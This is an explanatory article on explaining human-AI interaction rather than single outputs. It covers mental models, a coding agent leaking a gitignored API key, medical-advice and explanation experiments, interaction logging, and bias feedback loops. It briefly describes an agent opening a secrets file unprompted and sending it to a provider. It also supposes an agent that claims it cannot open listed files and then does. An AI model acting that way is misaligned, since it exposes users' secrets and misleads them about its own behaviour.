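# Explaining human-AI interaction as a whole

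## What does it mean to explain an interaction rather than an output?

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use them, oversee them or are affected by their decisions. Most of its methods produce output explanations, which explain why a system produced one particular output, such as a diagnosis, a loan refusal or a line of code. An interaction explanation instead accounts for what a person and an AI system did together, including results that neither would have reached alone. The methods for constructing one come from automated planning, human factors, causal inference, human-computer interaction and research on language models.

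An example from software development shows the difference. Programmers list files containing passwords and access keys in a text file called .gitignore, which tells Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, to leave them out of the shared record. Many programmers now work with a coding agent, a language-model system that opens files, runs commands and edits code on its own. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), proposing a workshop on *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a user who believes that such an agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. The agent can read them, and the user inadvertently sends sensitive data to a third-party provider, typically the company whose servers run the language model.

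Sanchez and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and product documentation and user forums show how someone might form the belief. Docker's documentation for its agent software describes .gitignore as a display filter that leaves files out of the agent's listings and searches but doesn't stop its file-reading tool from opening them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, calls "Claude cannot see it" the most common false belief among new users. It adds that a written request not to read secrets states a preference but doesn't enforce it.

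Some users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had better grounds for this belief. One bug report, *Security Issue*, quotes Cursor's documentation as promising that the editor automatically ignores files listed in .gitignore. Another, *Cursor reads .env files by default*, complains that version 2.5.17 changed which files the editor ignores, so a user's correct belief became wrong with the update. In a third thread, *Dot env files are being read by the agent*, a user had guessed that the agent saw only the names of secrets, with the values masked. Someone replied that the editor's index leaves out files listed in .gitignore, but the agent can still see and edit them. These few complaints don't show how common the belief is, but they make it look like a reasonable mistake.

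### Three questions about one leak

Suppose a user asks an agent for a short Python program that passes an API key (a password that identifies one program to another) to a weather service. The agent finds the key in secrets.json, which is listed in .gitignore, and writes a line of code that loads it from there. We can ask why the agent gave this output, why the user and agent reached this point, or what the user should expect next. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for the others.

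The output, a line of code that loads the key from a file, is easy to explain. The user mentioned a key in the request, the folder contained one, and loading a key from a file is better practice than pasting it into the code. An engineer with full access to the language model might confirm all of this and still learn nothing about the leak, because the line of code is correct. The key left the machine earlier, when the agent opened the file and included its contents in the text it sends to the provider.

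Explaining how the pair got here takes two facts, one about each party. The programmer left a live key in the folder because they thought .gitignore was a barrier, and the agent's file-reading tool does not treat it as one. If either fact had been different, the key would probably have stayed where it was. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that people who talk about "AI systems" very often mean assemblages of humans and AI, with the human part left implicit, and that nobody can explain an assemblage by explaining only the model inside it. They imagine a software seller, Aziz, whose pricing tool recommends a price and displays the main factors behind it, such as sales quotas and what other clients pay. Aziz bids, and the client finds the price too high and walks out. The model was accurate and the explanation was on the screen. But Aziz could not see that more than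 65% of his peers had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Aziz was missing facts about the circumstances of the sale, while the programmer was missing a fact about the tool, but explaining the model's reasoning would not explain either failure.

The order of moves matters too. *Socioduality* (Çögenli, 2026) points out that two exchanges can end in the same judgement even though the person checked the AI's contribution in one and simply accepted it in the other, and the final output doesn't show the difference. Its smallest unit of analysis is therefore a sequence of three moves, A₁ → B₁ → A₂, in which B₁ must respond to A₁ and observably contribute to A₂. The evidence so far is thin (six recorded interactions, coded by language models), but the unit fits the leak well enough. A₁ is the request, B₁ is the program,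 and A₂ is whatever the user does next, such as running the program or asking which files the agent opened. A transcript would preserve all of this, but not the user's belief about .gitignore, which nobody typed.

The same shift of unit appears in epistemology, on the question of when an outsider may rely on a result. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that a patient or a regulator is justified in accepting what a person and an AI system produce together to the extent that the whole process, including the rules for how each contributes, is reliable for the task. An AI system that is unreliable by itself can still be part of a reliable process if those rules limit its influence. The leak is the reverse case, in which an agent writes correct code within an unsafe process.

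An explanation of what to expect next has to generalise beyond one request. A user who hears only that the agent read secrets.json because the request mentioned a key may conclude that other requests are safe. It would be more useful to know that the agent can open any file its tools reach, even one listed in .gitignore, unless a setting enforced by the software blocks it. Even that answer can go out of date, as Cursor users' expectations did after an update.

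### Mental models

The user's belief about .gitignore is part of a mental model, the set of beliefs about how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do and decide how to act. The term comes from cognitive psychology. *What are mental models?*, an introduction from the Mental Models Global Laboratory, traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as experimenting on a diagram in the mind, and to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of reasoning in his book *Mental Models* (1983), and researchers then applied it to the design of devices and computer systems.

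The term "mental model" changed meaning when people who study devices adopted it. In Johnson-Laird's theory, each model represents a single possibility, and a reasoner may build a model for one problem and then abandon it. People who study devices usually mean a lasting body of knowledge about a particular machine. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Research Council report from the late 1980s, distinguishes this knowledge from merely knowing what to type. Many users of the Michigan Terminal System, an early operating system, printed their files by memorising nearly meaningless command strings. The report defines a mental model as also including knowledge of what the system contains, how it works and why it works that way. Users can "run" such a model by imagining an action and working out what would follow.

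A false mental model is dangerous because people can use it to reason about new problems. A programmer may add key files to .gitignore out of habit, perhaps with no view about agents. But one who reasons that the agent sees the project through Git, and that Git hides those files, will confidently and wrongly conclude that the agent can't see them.

Researchers have not used the term "mental model" consistently. Sanchez and colleagues complain that it is not clearly separated from related concepts such as folk theories, and that researchers elicit mental models with methods too different to compare. The older report had already identified a simpler source of confusion with the question "models of what, held by whom?" Some researchers meant the user's model of the software, others the engineer's model of the design, and others the researcher's model of the user.

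### Four models and their notation

*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) sets out a notation used by researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal. A superscript names the party that a model describes, and a subscript names the party that holds it. The subscript is omitted when the two are the same. R stands for "robot", which includes software agents, and H for the human. A tilde marks an estimate.

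| Symbol | What it is | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| $M^R$ | The system's own model: the goals, actions, costs and facts by which it actually acts | The agent can open any file its tools reach |
| $M_h^R$ | The person's model of the system | The agent cannot open files on the .gitignore list |
| $M_r^H$ | The system's model of the person: goals, knowledge and abilities | The user wants a working weather program and a key that stays private |
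| $\tilde{M}_h^R$ | The system's estimate of the person's model of it | Whatever the agent represents about what the user thinks it can open, possibly nothing |

$M^R$ and $M_h^R$ have the same form, so they can be compared item by item. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write a planning model as $\langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal, and a cost for each action. An action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, makes the facts in $\mathrm{adds}(a)$ true, and makes the facts in $\mathrm{dels}(a)$ false. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true. The agent can carry out $a$ when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the result is the state $(s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a)$.

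The leak takes two lines in this form. Grant that the user knows that whatever the agent reads goes to the provider. The action of reading a file $f$ then has the same effect in both models, $\mathrm{adds} = \{\mathrm{sent}(f)\}$, but different preconditions:

- in $M^R$, $\mathrm{pre} = \{\mathrm{exists}(f)\}$
- in $M_h^R$, $\mathrm{pre} = \{\mathrm{exists}(f), \mathrm{unlisted}(f)\}$

The file secrets.json exists and is listed in .gitignore, so the agent's model allows the action but the user's model does not. This means sent(secrets.json) can become true only in the agent's model. Such a difference is called a model mismatch. Here the models differ in a single precondition, and telling the user about it would be a small example of model reconciliation, planning researchers' term for explaining a decision by correcting the beliefs that make it puzzling.

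A coding agent need not contain any such list of preconditions. $M^R$ may be only an observer's description of how the agent behaves, and Zahedi and colleagues require only that one can derive decisions from a model. They also add a model $M^*$ of the true task, which neither party knows, and treat $M^R$ as the model the agent ascribes to itself. In the table, $M^R$ is the model by which the agent acts, and the difference matters in practice. If an agent assures its user that it cannot open listed files and then opens one, its description of itself was a poor guide to the model by which it acts.

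The two models that the system holds about the person's side are also easy to confuse. Suppose $M_r^H$ is accurate, and the agent has inferred from .gitignore that the user wants the key kept private. It writes a program that loads the key from the file and never displays it. This serves the user's goal as the agent represents it, but the agent has already sent the key to the provider by opening the file. An accurate $\tilde{M}_h^R$ would have been more useful here, because it would have included the user's expectation that the file stays closed, and the agent could have asked before opening it.

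Not all mismatches stay hidden like this one. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes a search-and-rescue robot and a distant human commander who start with the same map. The robot finds debris across the shortest route and takes a longer one. The commander, whose $M_h^R$ still contains the open route, sees an odd detour and has a reason to ask about it. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people typically want an explanation when behaviour does not fit their model, and they ask for fewer explanations from those they trust. The programmer has no such reason to ask, because the weather program runs and nothing on the screen conflicts with $M_h^R$. The more the programmer trusts the agent, the less likely they are to ask, and a system that explains itself only on request would never explain the mismatch.

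Kambhampati's commander mostly watches, as humans do in much of the early planning work. Zahedi and colleagues widened the framework to cover people who act. Explaining the leak requires this wider version because the programmer left a live key in the folder, and that action followed from $M_h^R$.

### Explanation as a joint process

Another literature on explanation and interaction studies how explaining happens. In 2020 a group around the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld proposed that explainer and listener build an explanation together. Their example is a job seeker to whom an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training. Before the conversation starts, nobody can tell whether this person wants a justification to challenge or advice on the next step, so the exchange partly determines what needs explaining. The explainer has to infer the listener's understanding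 from signals, compare it with what the listener ought to grasp, and adjust its help as both the understanding and the target change. Part of the support comes from an experiment by Clark and Krych, in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. The task was not an explanatory one, however, and the group says that such findings still need checking in explanatory dialogue.

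The inferred understanding in this proposal closely resembles $\tilde{M}_h^R$, but has a time index and a narrower subject. The proposal concerns the method of explaining, however, while an interaction explanation is defined by what it explains. When a bank's chatbot answers a customer's follow-up questions about a loan refusal, the two build an explanation together, but it explains a single output. An incident report on the leaked key explains an interaction, but its readers contribute nothing to it. The programmer and agent jointly explain an interaction when they review the session together, with the agent listing the files it opened and the programmer saying which ones were a surprise.

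### The person and the machine as one unit

The idea of studying a person and a machine together is much older than explainable AI. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods made the joint cognitive system the basic unit of cognitive systems engineering, an approach that took shape in the early 1980s amid failures of computerised control such as the Three Mile Island accident. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, explains that a person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system but a person alone is not, and that the analyst draws the system's boundary to suit the purpose of the analysis. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, applied a related idea, distributed cognition, to the landing of an MD-80 airliner. The crew needs a different minimum speed for each wing setting. They look up the aircraft's weight on a display, turn a booklet to the card for that weight, prop the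 card where both pilots can see it, and slide markers on two airspeed dials to match. The remembering takes place across cards, dials and people, and Hutchins argues that such a system has cognitive properties that can't be reduced to those of the individual pilots. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh set the limits of a cognitive process by the functional relationships among its parts, wherever those parts are.

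Explaining the leak means including the provider's server in the analysis, because an analyst who looked only at the programmer's own machine would see a working program and no incident. Agents also differ from the cockpit's cards and dials, which stay as the crew leaves them. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) notes that AI systems can initiate actions themselves, and in this case the agent opened secrets.json without being told to. The pilots read the speed card in the same way and then confirm aloud that each has checked the other's dial. In the programmer's case, Git uses .gitignore as a list of files not to track, the agent's software uses it to filter listings, and the programmer assumes it blocks access, but no step in the work reveals the difference.

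## What do explanations of single outputs leave unexplained?

The leaked key is one example, so it can't show how often good outputs lead to bad results. A randomised experiment on medical advice comes closer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of an illness and asked what care they would seek and which medical conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

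When given the descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The experiment tested advice, not explanations of advice, but it shows that people can fail to reach a correct answer with a model that can produce it alone.

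### Where the answer was lost

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, so participants had to decide what to pass on. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

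| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurs before the participant has any advice to accept or reject. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. They also describe a participant with the gallstones scenario who never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this early loss the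 "preformulation gap". Doctors deal with it by interviewing the patient, since patients may not know which symptoms matter.

The models caused some of the loss. In two transcripts, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused its response on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". The way patients talk may also affect accuracy, even when they leave nothing out. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used a language model to retell medical exam questions in patients' voices, checked that the retellings kept the facts, and found that clinical language models were less accurate on them.

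The second drop comes after the model has answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. When asked to justify their choices, two participants gave reasons such as the AI having "seemed pretty confident". Another had held back a symptom to test whether the model's suggestion would fit it.

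Part of these drops may be due to participants giving short answers. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the list, so longer answers had more chances to be correct. Participants could also name conditions that the model never mentioned, so the table compares averages and does not follow individual answers from one row to the next. Neither problem explains why the control group did better, since the same scoring applied to everyone.

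Participants with a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone managed only 56.3%, so their own judgement was a large part of the trouble here. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) warns that the way a test poses the question also affects how well health chatbots seem to judge urgency.

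An explanation of the output could show a participant why Command R+ suggested the conditions it did, given the message it received. It would not ordinarily include the location of a pain that the participant never described. Nor would it explain how the participant chose among the suggestions, which happened after the output was complete.

In two other conversations, both participants had the scenario for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency by the model, and it may be, but only one of the messages mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, so that detail may explain the different advice. An analyst could distinguish these possibilities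 by resending each message many times, with that detail added or removed and nothing else changed. This would test a counterfactual about what GPT-4o would have advised if the participant had included or omitted the detail. Explaining why one participant left it out would take a different kind of evidence.

### Benchmarks, simulated patients and newer models

Developers usually test medical models without patients, and those tests did little to predict these failures. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

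The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose wrongly. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients weakly predicted people's choices of care and did not predict the conditions they named.

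Newer simulations match people in some respects but not others. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compares how people and simulated people plan to check information. Among people, each extra point on a short cognitive test was associated with 1.24 times the odds of planning to ask friends or family about a medication. Simulated people running on Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not show this increase, although all three models reproduced people's pattern for consulting official records. Every simulated person running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on the test, so there were no differences in score to study.

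The Bean experiment also used old models. Its data were collected between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since. heise's *Medicine* reports a comparison in which GPT-5.2 and other leading general models beat specialised clinical tools in all three areas tested, though no patients used the models in that comparison. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether their users would benefit. A newer model could close much of the first gap just by asking better questions.

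A more recent experiment gives some support to that idea. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults talked to a chatbot before a medical appointment. Some used a version that gathered clinical context, explained what to expect and built a prioritised list of questions for the doctor. Others used a version with minimal instructions. The researchers, who work at Google, conclude that chatbots can safely help people prepare and that the structured version helps more. Both versions used the same language model, so the extra benefit came from how the chatbot conducted the conversation. Preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether to call an ambulance, however, so this was not a repeat of the Bean experiment. Clinicians' ratings and participants' own ratings were not significantly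 correlated, which is a reason to collect both.

### When an explanation changes the decision

Besides being incomplete, an explanation of a single output can change what it is supposed to clarify, because the person reads it before deciding. The best-known experiments on this predate today's language models.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union between October 2019 and June 2020. A model built from many decision trees rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw six factors behind the rating, chosen by SHAP, a standard method for estimating how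 much each piece of information contributed to a prediction.

The comparison between the two groups covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk. When the six factors did not include a university degree, counsellors who saw the factors were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When the factors included a degree, the gap grew by another 10 points. The model treated a degree as raising the risk of long-term unemployment, and counsellors apparently believed the opposite. Most of the extra errors came when counsellors overrode the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew counsellors' attention to the disputed factor and away from other relevant ones.

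The list probably made the counsellors' model of the system, $M_h^R$, more accurate, because it showed them how the tool treated a degree. Their decisions still got worse. The disagreement was about the labour market, and learning the tool's assumptions gave them no reason to think those assumptions were right.

The experiment covered only six job centres, so a difference between centres could look like an effect of the explanations. The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the pattern of overrides in the control group rather than asking them. Many of the outcomes also occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the link between having a degree and unemployment may have been unusual. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the same kind of conflict could improve decisions when the human knows something the model does not.

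*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a more controlled experiment. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped people decide more accurately, but in those studies the AI alone would have done better. This experiment therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that the two together could be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer.

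On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more willing to accept the advice in both cases, but appropriate reliance also requires rejecting bad advice.

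Later findings are mixed. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reviews studies in which detailed explanations improved understanding, others in which they encouraged over-reliance, and one in which letting users help shape the explanation reduced over-reliance. In the paper's own survey, people's preferences among six types of explanation depended on the person and the situation. But preferences are a poor guide to which explanations improve decisions. In the Bansal experiment, 53% of participants judging beer reviews found explanations written by a human expert useful, compared with 38% for AI-generated ones, but the expert's explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

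### What a record has to contain

Because Bean and colleagues had written the scenario, they could tell that a participant had left out a symptom. An ordinary chat log would show only a short question about stomach pain and a reasonable reply, so anyone studying real use has to record more than the conversation.

Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, propose a format for doing so, the Human-AI Interaction Description Language (HAIDL). It treats an interaction as a change in the state of the work:

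$$I_i: S_i \xrightarrow{(R_i,\,A_i,\,F_i)} S_{i+1}$$

Here $S_i$ is the state before the interaction, such as the user's code and any error on the screen, $R_i$ is the request, $A_i$ is the AI's response, and $F_i$ is the user's assessment of the response, given explicitly or shown by what they do next. The next interaction starts from the new state, $S_{i+1}$. Each stored record has seven parts: the request together with the state that prompted it, the full prompt sent to the model, the response, the feedback, the task, details of the model, and details of the record itself, such as its time. Standard monitoring tools for language models store the prompt and response but not the user's situation. An older format for recording programmers' work has no way to record AI assistance.

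HAIDL keeps observations separate from interpretations. An error message in the user's notebook is an observation. If the user asks for help while that error is present, an explicit rule labels the request as error recovery:

$$\text{ErrorOutput}(S_i),\; I_i \;\Rightarrow_K\; \text{ErrorRecovery}(I_i)$$

The symbol $\Rightarrow_K$ marks a conclusion drawn from the data, so a reader who doubts the label can inspect the rule and the evidence behind it.

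Taufer and colleagues tried the format in a university data engineering course with 35 students and four assignments, which gave 140 combinations of student and assignment and about 800 recorded interactions. Half the class was supposed to have the assistant for two of the assignments and the other half for the remaining two. In 37 combinations, a student had access but never used it. The chat log is empty both for a student who needs no help and for one who is stuck and won't ask, but the students' notebooks showed how much of their code had run. The researchers used the notebooks to class 23 combinations as self-sufficient and 17 as struggling with little or no use of the assistant. The number of requests had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of successfully run sections of code, so it was nearly useless as a guide to progress.

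These labels are still guesses about people. Code can run without errors and still be wrong, and a student who never used this assistant might have used another one or asked a friend. Taufer and colleagues do not claim that the assistant made students' work better or worse. In 26 combinations, students used it when they were not supposed to have it, which would have complicated any attempt to measure such an effect.

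HAIDL also has no field for what the user believes, such as the programmer's assumption about .gitignore. Other researchers have asked users directly. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of patients using language models over time, collected transcripts along with patients' reasons for asking, the effect on their emotions and what a doctor later told them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered a medical exam question, read an analysis by a model such as GPT-5.1 and could then revise their answer. The researchers encouraged them to highlight the passages that had influenced them. This method records the decision before and after the analysis, though people may not know what swayed them.

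### Could better output explanations be enough?

Someone who favours output explanations could accept all these results and blame poor explanations. Suppose GPT-4o had told the person with the headache that it was recommending rest because they had not mentioned a sudden onset, and that a sudden headache would need emergency care. This explains a single output, and it might well have brought out the missing symptom. The case for such explanations is strongest when the person shares the system's model of the task, which covers what the decision is and how the relevant facts affect it. The person then only needs to see which facts the system used.

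Choosing what to mention is difficult because the headache sufferer had left out countless facts, nearly all of them irrelevant. To pick the useful one, the system would need some idea of what this person might know but not have said, which is part of its model of the person, $M_r^H$. The explanation would still be about one output, but the system would have to reason about the interaction to produce it. None of these experiments tested such an explanation.

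Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a task model with the AI is not enough for explanations to help people catch its mistakes. Most people and a well-trained classifier should agree on what makes a beer review favourable, yet explanations still led participants to accept more of the classifier's mistakes. Book reviews were the exception, with explanations raising participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. However, they point out that most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. Unlike the employment counsellors, participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, and one stopped following the AI after two wrong answers.

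Disagreement about the task can be useful. Bansal and colleagues cite a medical model that had learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts who saw this suspected a spurious correlation because it contradicted what they knew. However, they were looking at an explanation of the model's general behaviour, not of a single prediction.

The evidence is therefore most favourable to output explanations when people can judge the answer for themselves and soon learn whether they were right. Even then, an output explanation can miss the harm altogether, as it would have with the leaked key.

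## How can a person and an AI system be modelled as one system?

A model must include both the machine's state and the user's belief to represent a mismatch like the one behind the leaked key. Cognitive systems engineers had already treated person and machine as one unit, but a joint model also needs rules for how the pair changes from one moment to the next.

Researchers have modelled a person and an AI system as one system in two ways. Combined state models pair each state of the machine with the state the user believes it is in, and researchers then search for pairs that conflict. Feedback models track how a number, such as the size of a bias or the strength of a belief, changes as the person and the AI system influence each other's responses.

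### Searching for conflicts between belief and machine

Combined state models grew out of work on automation surprises, in which operators struggle to understand what an automatic system is doing or what their own actions will cause. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu observe in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that such failures are hard to anticipate because they come from unexpected interactions between parts of the system. Formal verification searches for them systematically by checking a mathematical model of the system against a requirement.

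Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* describes the machine as a list of states and the events that move it between them. The user triggers some events, and others happen automatically. The user's model of the machine has the same form but is usually smaller, since no display or manual describes everything a machine does. In the notation used earlier, the machine's model is $M^R$ and the user's is $M_h^R$. The method runs the two side by side.

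In an invented example, an altitude controller has three states, Hold, Climb-A and Climb-B, but its display shows only "Hold" or "Climb". Pressing Start moves it from Hold to Climb-A and does nothing during a climb. After a while the controller switches from Climb-A to Climb-B by itself, without changing the display. Pressing Level returns it to Hold from Climb-A but does nothing in Climb-B. The user believes that pressing Level always puts the controller in Hold.

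The search begins with the pair (Hold, Hold), where the first entry is the machine's state and the second is the user's belief. It applies every possible event to that pair, adds any new pairs to the list, and does the same for each new pair until no more appear. This table omits events that change nothing.

| Current pair | Event | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (Hold, Hold) | User presses Start | (Climb-A, Climb) |
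| (Climb-A, Climb) | User presses Level | (Hold, Hold) |
| (Climb-A, Climb) | Controller switches by itself | (Climb-B, Climb) |
| (Climb-B, Climb) | User presses Level | **(Climb-B, Hold)** |
| (Climb-B, Hold) | User presses Start | (Climb-B, Climb) |

In the pair in bold, the aircraft is still climbing but the user believes it has levelled off. The search also finds the shortest route to this pair, in which the user presses Start, waits for the automatic switch, and then presses Level. The display still reads "Climb", so an attentive user would notice the mismatch, but only after relying on the Level button, which did nothing.

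Heymann and Degani call a pair like (Climb-B, Hold) an error state, because the user's model gives the wrong mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a displayed change that the user's model doesn't include. The controller would have a blocking state if it could also return to Hold by itself on reaching its target, but the user thought only the button could do that. Their 2002 paper on verification adds the augmenting state, in which the user's model includes a change that the machine cannot make. (Climb-B, Climb) is an augmenting state because the user correctly believes the machine is climbing but wrongly thinks that Level will end the climb.

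A designer could remove the conflict by displaying Climb-A and Climb-B separately and telling users that Level works only in Climb-A. The user's belief would then change whenever the controller did, and the search would find three pairs, all in agreement. Correcting the belief alone also helps, because a user who knows that Level sometimes does nothing can wait for the display to read "Hold" before concluding that the aircraft has levelled. But they still can't predict what the button will do, which matters if they need to know before pressing it.

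Heymann and Degani describe a similar problem in a proposed vehicle transmission with eight internal states. The driver needs to know only the current gear (low, medium or high) and which gear comes next. When the driver pushes the lever up from low gear, the transmission shifts to medium from two of the internal states and to high from a third, so the driver cannot predict the result from a display that reads only "low". Heymann and Degani consider a display that divides low gear into two modes, so that the driver can tell which gear comes next without tracking all eight states. Their method is meant to find the smallest display that is enough for the task.

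The computer scientist John Rushby applied the same idea to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In a simulator study, a captain set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched into the mode that levels it off. A moment later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. Rushby wrote out the autopilot and a plausible version of a pilot's mental model of it as two lists of states and events. A program that explores every reachable combination then found the conflict.

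The reliability of such a search depends on how well the user's model matches what users believe. Heymann and Degani take this model from the display, the manual and any training, so if the search finds no problems, someone who has learned this material can follow the machine. Actual users may believe something else, as the programmer did about .gitignore. The search also finds what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it will.

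Size is another limit. Twenty independent on-off settings give more than a million machine states. Software can search that many, but only if someone can specify the settings and how each event changes them.

### How a small bias can grow

A single button press can cause a conflict between states. Other joint outcomes build up over many exchanges and are awkward to describe as a list of states.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a manager scores job applicants out of 100 and rates one group 4 points too low. An AI system learns from the manager's scores and returns the bias multiplied by $k$. The manager then moves a fraction $w$ of the way from their own scores towards the AI's, and the system learns from the new scores. If $b_t$ is the manager's bias after $t$ rounds, then

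$$b_{t+1} = b_t + w(kb_t - b_t) = b_t\,[1 + w(k-1)]$$

With $k = 1.5$ and $w = 0.4$, the bias grows by a fifth each round, from 4 points to about 10 after five rounds. It would stay at 4 if the AI copied the manager exactly ($k = 1$) or the manager ignored the AI ($w = 0$), so the growth depends on both parties' behaviour, though this does not settle how to divide responsibility for it. The same loop can also reduce a bias. With $k = 0.5$, the 4 points would shrink to about 1.3 after five rounds.

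The growth depends on the AI learning again after every round. If it learned once and kept returning a bias of 6 points, the manager's bias would reach about 5.8 points after five rounds and never exceed 6. Whether the AI keeps learning therefore affects how to interpret the best-known experiments on such loops.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65.3% of new groups. In the equation, $k$ was about 5.

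Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. They judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's judgement, and could change their answer. The important measure was their first judgement, before they saw the classifier's. The share of first judgements that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before the interaction to an average of 56.3% during it, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant rise.

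The classifier exaggerated the bias because the judgements it learned from were noisy. It reproduced a 3-point bias when Glickman and Sharot added one to accurate labels, but called every group "more sad" when they added the same bias to random labels. The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so the classifier could do best by always guessing the more common answer.

People gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI. When the classifier disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 32.7% of the time if they knew it was an AI, and 16.8% if the researchers had told them it was a person. For human answers, the figures were 31.8% when the researchers presented them as an AI's and 11.3% when participants knew they came from a person. So $w$ depends partly on the person's mental model, and changing what people believe about a system could strengthen or weaken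 the loop even if the system stays the same.

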